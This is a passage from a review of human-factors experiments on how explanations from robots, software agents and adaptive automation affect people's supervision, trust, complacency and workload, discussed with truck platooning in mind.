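How often people lost the game also depended on when the error occurred. People without the explanation lost most often around an early error and least often around a late one. An explanation may therefore matter most while a robot is unfamiliar, even within a single minute, but the two groups did not differ reliably around either the early or the late error.

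Participants left longer gaps between key presses when the robot made an error. Rosenthal and Carter take this as a sign that participants were watching the robot more. However, participants also had to press the report button to the left of the laptop, and reaching for it may have caused part of the delay.

### What the fading effect rests on

Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps people through the first encounters with a new robot and then stops mattering. Their introduction supports this by comparing the explained group's first two runs with its own last run. Their results section compares the explained group with the unexplained group on each map. These comparisons can disagree, as two invented sets of results show:

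| Average games lost | First two maps | Last map |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Others catch up:** explanation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Others catch up:** no explanation | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| **Benefit wears off:** explanation | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| **Benefit wears off:** no explanation | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The gap between the groups, 0.6 games on the first two maps and zero on the last, could have closed in two ways. If the others caught up with the explained group, the explanation saved people some learning and they lost nothing later. If the benefit wore off, the explained group got worse, perhaps because people learned from the robot's errors that the explanation was unreliable. The explained group's scores alone would show no change in the first case and a decline in the second.

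Comparing the two groups on the same map isolates the effect of the explanation better than comparing runs within one group, because both groups have had equal practice on the same maps. Differences between one group's runs also reflect practice, the change of map and the errors people have already seen. The significant results come from a test of whether the gap between the groups changed, so the evidence that the effect fades comes from the group comparison. Rosenthal and Carter also say in their discussion that the group without explanations improved by the third run, which would mean the effect faded because that group was catching up.

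The evidence for a gap on the first two maps is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Rosenthal and Carter found no significant difference between the groups on any single map, although they wrote in a figure caption that the explained group made "significantly more" key presses on the first two. The size of a gap can change reliably from map to map even if the gap is not reliably above zero on any of them.

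The order of the maps was also fixed, so the third run was always on the city map. The gap may have shrunk because people had got used to the robots, or because of something about that map. The number of forbidden squares probably wasn't the reason, since the gap appeared with 10 squares on the Egypt map and 3 on the space map, then shrank with 5 on the city map. An experimenter would have to vary the order to separate the effects of map and practice.

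The result suggests that a briefing may help a lead driver most during the first shifts with a follower. But each person played for only about three minutes in total, so the experiment can't show how many shifts the benefit would last.

### Does attention to the game mean trust?

Rosenthal and Carter treat attention to the game as a measure of trust. They call this neglect tolerance, which here means a person's willingness to do their own task while the robot acts alone. The measure has the advantage of relying on behavior rather than on people's ratings of their own trust. But someone may neglect a robot because they trust it, because they care more about the game, or because they have no attention left. The instructions asked people to play as well as possible while monitoring the robot, but did not say how to weigh missed errors against lost games.

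Even if neglect does reflect trust, the trust may be mistaken. People who heard that the robot was programmed to avoid certain squares could reasonably expect it to enter them rarely, and look away more, but it entered a forbidden square in two of every participant's three runs. The explanation described what the robot was supposed to do, not how often it failed. A follower's driver who hears "programmed to stop if the signal is lost" would likewise not learn how often the follower fails to stop.

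The supervision score could show whether looking away from the robot did harm. If people play better with the explanation and still catch every error in time, then without it they were watching the robot more than they needed to. If they play better but miss more errors, the explanation has made them neglect the robot. In this experiment, people reported errors quickly and accurately with or without the explanation, which is mildly reassuring.

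The supervision task was probably too easy to reveal much neglect, though. Each group also saw only 60 errors in total. If the explanation had raised the share of missed errors from 2% to 5%, the number missed would have risen from about one to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A more decisive experiment would vary the robot's real error rate separately from the explanation and record where people look. Someone whose trust is justified looks away from a reliable robot but watches it again when it starts making errors, while someone who has become complacent keeps looking away. The robot should also make some errors that the explanation doesn't cover, such as stopping in the wrong place, because people may look only for the error they have heard about.

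### What the questionnaires picked up

After each run, participants rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7. When it had made an error, they rated it less dependable and less reliable, and said they trusted it less. The explanation alone had no statistically significant effect on any rating, though its effect on wariness came closest (p = 0.068).

Rosenthal and Carter conclude that the game detected subtle changes in trust that the questionnaires missed. This may be right for the explanation, but the questionnaires detected the effect of the robot's errors more clearly than the game did. The errors affected most of the trust ratings, with p-values below 0.0001 for several. In the game, they had a modest effect on the gaps between key presses (p = 0.029) and no significant effect on the number of key presses (p = 0.080). The paper's introduction states that the questionnaires showed no difference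 in trust after errors, which its own results contradict.

Two of the ratings suggest that people with the explanation adjusted to what they saw. They were more likely to say that the robot was malfunctioning after a run with an error than after one without. People without the explanation gave ratings in between, probably because nobody had told them that entering the square was a fault. After a run with an early error, people with the explanation also agreed more strongly that they had spent more time watching the robot than playing, compared with a run without errors. If they did go back to watching after an early error, that is evidence against complacency, but the rating is only a self-report.

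Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding show what people think of an explanation but not whether it works. They recommend also measuring behaviour, for example by asking people what the agent will do next. In the Snake experiment, the experimenter could have stopped the robot in front of a comet and asked whether it would turn. People who always answered yes would have learned the robot's purpose but not its error rate.

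Gyevnar and Towers also point out that a team can complete a task well without needing the explanation. A good Snake score alone is therefore weak evidence that someone understood the robot, so researchers need the prediction test, the game score and the supervision score together.

### Reasons for a convoy's route changes

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested explanations given during the task. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. All three followed the route autonomously. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested six detours in each half-hour mission, and the participant had to accept or reject each one. Two of the six were wrong.

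Participants also had to find hostile targets in the vehicles' camera views and click on them with a mouse. Like driving, this search competed with supervision for the eyes and hands, but it did not require continuous steering, so participants could pause it briefly without a vehicle leaving the road. They also read messages from a commander and answered 18 questions about the situation in each mission.

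In the first experiment, 60 people worked in three groups of 20, each with a different version of RoboLeader's messages:

- **Recommendation only:** the agent suggested a detour.
- **Reason:** the agent also gave the reason for the detour, such as a threat or fog on the route.
- **Reason and age:** the agent also showed how long ago it had received the information, for example one, four or six hours.

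A map showed possible hazards on the planned route, and the commander's messages confirmed whether a hazard was real or had cleared. All participants therefore had the information needed to spot a wrong suggestion. They knew nothing about the detour, except that the experimenters had told them it was at least as safe as the planned route.

| Agent's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | People who accepted none | Time taken to accept a wrong suggestion |
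|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 2 of 20 | 8.0 s |
| Reason | 1.14 | 9 of 20 | 6.1 s |
| Reason and age | 2.65 | 6 of 20 | 7.9 s |

Supervisors accepted almost two thirds fewer wrong suggestions when given the reason. Adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. Both differences were statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

People who correctly rejected a wrong suggestion took about 7.5 seconds with or without the reason. Those who wrongly accepted one despite having the reason were faster, at 6.1 seconds. Wright and colleagues suggest that these people thought less before deciding. They may also have skipped the reason. However, only 11 people contribute to that average, and the difference between right and wrong decisions within the group was not significant. The same table also gives overall decision times of 3 to 4 seconds, which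 are shorter than the averages for both right and wrong decisions. That is impossible for an ordinary average of the two.

### What the reasons cost

In a dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) reports that the reasons did not increase workload in the first experiment and appeared to improve target detection. The researchers had expected the reasons to raise workload and leave less attention for finding targets.

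The design helps explain why the explanations did not harm performance on the other task. Once a participant acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it, so no targets went past while they thought about the reason. A lead driver who reads "Stopping, GPS signal lost" gets no such pause. The experiment is good evidence that a reason can improve a decision, but it hardly tests whether people can read one without doing worse at the other task.

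The workload measures also covered long periods. Participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index after all three missions. An eye tracker recorded pupil size and the number and length of fixations, the periods when the eyes rest on one point. The researchers averaged these measures over whole missions. With six suggestions in half an hour, people who spent 8 seconds on each would have spent less than 3% of the mission on them, so even a sharp rise in effort while reading would barely change the average. The researchers used the eye data to estimate effort. A study of driving would also need to measure how long people looked away from the road for each message.

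The rate of 12 suggestions an hour is at least realistic for a follower truck, since it falls within the range of hourly signal losses in Missouri. A driving study could measure how each message affects steering by comparing the ten seconds after a message with similar moments without one.

### Why the reason helped and its age did not

The reason was probably useful because it narrowed down what participants had to check against the commander's messages. If RoboLeader suggests a detour because of fog, and the commander has reported that the fog has cleared, the participant can see that the suggestion is out of date. Without the reason, they have to work out which hazard the agent is responding to and remember the right message while searching for targets.

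People who saw the age of the information had another fact to weigh but no clear way to use it. For example, it was unclear whether a four-hour-old report of a threat was too old to act on. Wright and colleagues call such information ambiguous and suggest that it encouraged complacency. People may instead have tried hard to use the age and reached the wrong answer. The decision times fit this second explanation a little better, since people who saw the age took about as long to accept wrong suggestions as people who were given no reason.

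The time since a signal was lost would be less ambiguous if the person had a rule for using it. If a driver knows that the Missouri follower stops after 45 seconds without a signal, "Signal lost 30 seconds ago" means a stop may be 15 seconds away. The convoy result is therefore a reason to avoid facts that people can't interpret, but not to leave out times altogether.

In the second experiment, the map also showed possible hazards on the proposed detour. According to Wright, the reason then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Participants could compare the two routes, and they rejected more suggestions whether or not they had the reason. Among participants given only the reason, the extra map information made no difference to complacency. This suggests that the reason and the extra map information helped in much the same way, so a person who had one gained little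 from the other. A driver with a clear camera view of the follower may likewise gain less from a reason than a driver who can't see the follower.

Adding the age again appeared to make decisions worse in the second experiment. The reasons did not raise overall workload, and participants reported less mental demand and more satisfaction with their performance. But they did no better at the other task, detecting targets. The apparent gain in the first experiment may have depended on how little people otherwise knew, or been due to chance.

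### Was it complacency?

Wright and colleagues counted every wrong suggestion that people accepted as complacent behaviour. This is open to the objection that Moray and Inagaki raised about missed failures, because accepting a bad suggestion doesn't show that someone checked too little. A participant who had no idea which suggestions were wrong would do best to accept them all:

| Strategy | Right decisions, out of 18 |
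|---|---:|
| Accept every suggestion | 12 |
| Toss a coin each time | 9 on average |
| Reject every suggestion | 6 |

Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of the eight were in the group that got no reasons. Some may have been complacent. Others may have decided that they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones and that a detour at least as safe as the planned route was nothing to worry about. Checking more carefully would have helped, since the commander's messages contained the answer, but it also took time away from the targets.

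The distinction matters to designers because a reason can help someone who is checking but can't work out what the agent is responding to, but won't help someone who accepts suggestions without reading them. An eye tracker could separate the two cases by showing whether people read the commander's messages and the reason before they decided. Without eye tracking, the experiment shows that reasons improved decisions when people knew little about the situation, but not whether the reasons made people more watchful.

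### Better decisions without a competing task

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, also found that more transparency improved decisions. For each mission, participants chose between two plans that an agent proposed for directing a group of uncrewed vehicles. The agent ranked the plans, and its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. Each participant used three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed its predictions and uncertainty.

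People used the agent more appropriately as the display became more transparent, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. But their only task was to judge the agent's plans, which the extra information helped them do. They did not have to steer, aim or track anything at the same time. The result supports the claim that explanations improve supervision, but it can't show whether the explanations would pass the break-even test for a driver, who has to take attention off the road to read them.

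However, more information can increase workload. Bond, a scientist at Soar Technology, compared low, medium and high transparency in a fishing task with autonomous systems. As transparency increased, performance and situation awareness stayed the same, but workload rose and participants became overwhelmed. Extra information may be less of a burden when it helps people make a decision, as it did for Mercado's participants, than when they have to read it and gain nothing.

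### When the agent takes over part of the person's own work

In the University of Michigan-Dearborn project, a person does two tasks and a software assistant shares one of them. According to the Automotive Research Center, the project's simulator lets researchers change how much the assistant reveals, how it communicates and through which sense. The project produced design guidelines and a 2025 conference paper, *Examining Transparency Needs and Display Features*. The center's summary includes no scores for either task, so it does not show whether the explanations helped.

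Sharing a task also changes what an explanation can do. In a truck pair, the follower's work becomes the driver's only if something goes wrong. In the Michigan simulator, the assistant's help reduces the person's workload, so scores can rise even if the person doesn't read or understand the messages. An experiment can isolate the effect of the explanation only if the assistant gives the same amount of help with and without it. The person in the simulator also watches the assistant to know which parts of the task are theirs at any moment, whereas the lead driver always knows who is steering which truck.

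In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of task sharing with continuous manual control. Twenty-four US Army aviators kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, responded to warning lights, set radio frequencies and managed fuel. An automated system could take over any of these tasks when it estimated that the aviator was overloaded, and hand them back when the load fell. The system scored about 80% to 85% on the tasks.

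Each aviator worked for four 10-minute periods. In two of them, a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the system would act, and let the aviator adjust the system's decisions to some extent. In the other two, the aviator saw only the switches that showed which tasks were automated. Vogl and colleagues also varied whether the system changed the tasks by itself or suggested a change and left the decision to the aviator.

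They conclude that the panel raised workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking, monitoring the lights and predicting what would happen next. Their table of averages shows the opposite for all but one of these claims, and the workload ratings hardly changed. The figures below are averages across the two ways of handing over tasks. A higher score is better on every measure except rated workload.

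| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joystick tracking | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Understanding the current situation | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Rated workload, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |

Aviators with the panel did significantly better at the lights, multitasking and prediction, but significantly worse at understanding the current situation. The differences in tracking and rated workload were not significant.

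A mix-up over signs could explain the conflict. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that a higher number meant higher workload, and may then have read the reversed scores as if higher still meant better. The reversal can't explain the prediction score, which they did not reverse. But the formula they used to separate the two displays gave that score a negative weight, which is easy to misread in the same way. Until they resolve the conflict, the averages give little support to their advice to hide the panel by default.

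The fall in understanding agrees with their conclusion. One question asked which tasks the system had recently automated, and aviators looking at a panel of workload estimates may have missed changes on the switches. An explanation of why the agent acts can evidently draw attention away from the display of what it is doing. The gain in prediction is harder to interpret, because one question asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with the agent.

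The result most relevant to driving is that the panel did not affect tracking. The panel was always visible, so aviators could choose when to look at it, unlike a message that arrives during a lane change. But the tracking task used a circle on a screen, with no traffic, and the automation sometimes did the tracking, so the average may not show brief losses of control. The panel also explained when the system would take over a task, while a driver supervising a follower needs to know whether the follower is driving well.

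Whether the aviators or the system decided on the handover had a clearer effect on some tasks than the panel did. The radio score averaged 69 when the aviators decided and 44 when the system took control by itself. The aviators also understood the situation better when they decided. On a measure of how much they watched the fuel task while it was automated, they scored 13% when they decided and 26% when the system did.

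The system took over a task to give the aviators more time, but they spent some of that time watching the system. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra watching as a lack of trust, much as Rosenthal and Carter interpret attention to the robot. It could also be a sensible response to a system that takes over without warning, since the aviator has to find out what it has just taken over.

### Results side by side

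The table summarizes the experiments with published results for each task. A blank cell means the experiment did not include or measure that item.

| Study | Task done by hand | What people supervised | Explanation cue | Effect on the task done by hand | Effect on supervision | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and Carter | Steering in Snake | A toy robot crossing a map | Which squares it was programmed to avoid, given beforehand | Possibly better on the first two maps, with a smaller gap on the last | No reliable difference in time to report errors | |
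| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | Clicking on targets in camera views | An agent suggesting detours | Reason, with or without its age | Appeared to improve | Far fewer wrong suggestions accepted with the reason; most of the gain lost when its age was added | No increase |
| Wright and colleagues, second experiment | Clicking on targets in camera views | The same, with more information on the map | Reason, with or without its age | No improvement | Little effect from the reason; apparently worse when its age was added | No overall increase |
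| Mercado and colleagues | | An agent proposing plans for several vehicles | Reasoning, then predictions and uncertainty | | Better decisions | No increase |
| Vogl and colleagues | Joystick tracking, with three other tasks | Automation that took over some of those tasks | Panel with workload estimates and limits | No difference in tracking | Worse understanding of the situation, better prediction | No difference in ratings |
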